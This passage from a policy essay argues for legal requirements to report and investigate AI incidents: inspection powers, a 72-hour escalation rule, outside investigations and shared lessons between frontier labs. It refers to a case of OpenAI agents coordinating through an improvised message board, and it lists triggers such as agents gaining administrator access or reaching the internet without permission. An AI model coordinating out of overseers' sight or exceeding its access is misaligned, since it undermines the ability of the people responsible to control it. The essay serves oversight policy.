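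The greatest drawback of investigating near misses internally is that each company has to discover the same problems for itself. When OpenAI found the flaw in its package service, it told the software's maker the next day, because the software industry has a routine for reporting flaws. OpenAI had no similar routine for telling other developers that its agents were organising themselves through a message board. METR notes that people have since reported improvised message boards among other companies' agents. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the attack shows the need for stronger requirements to share information.

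If an agency can inspect investigation files on demand, companies have a reason to investigate properly, since someone may read them. OSHA oversees far more plants than it has inspectors, but an AI agency could visit each of the five or so frontier labs every month. It would still need to know which files to open. A monthly list with one line on each investigation would mostly solve that and take little work to prepare. The law has to grant the power to inspect, because informal demands may fail. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records of the attack and got little, according to Mission Local.

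Escalation would bring the worst events to the agency without an inspector having to find them. METR has proposed a similar process, in which companies log incidents systematically and send the most serious ones for deeper study, ideally by independent researchers (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

Internal investigation is weakest at the decision to escalate. On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff judged that the evaluation could continue. They would probably have made the same decision under a rule that required them to judge whether the event was grave. The law could instead list facts that require escalation, such as an agent gaining administrator access, reaching the internet without permission or repeating behaviour that the company had already investigated. With a 72-hour deadline, a report on the 5 July discovery would have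 reached an agency by 8 July, three days before the break-in. Officials might not have understood the message board any better than OpenAI did, but they would have had a better chance if another company had already reported one.

For the most serious cases, the law could also set the terms of an outside investigation in advance. The agency would choose the investigators, who could trace the evidence back to the first warning and examine how the company responded. The company could ask to remove trade secrets and details that would help attackers, but the agency would decide.

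Escalation alone would miss patterns among events that no company considers serious. Developers could therefore also send the agency a short note on what they learned from each investigation, which the agency would pass on to other developers. There are so few frontier labs that competitors could often guess which one wrote a note, even if the agency removed the company's name. To protect the company, the notes would have to describe the failure and the fix in general terms, which would make them less useful to the engineers reading them.
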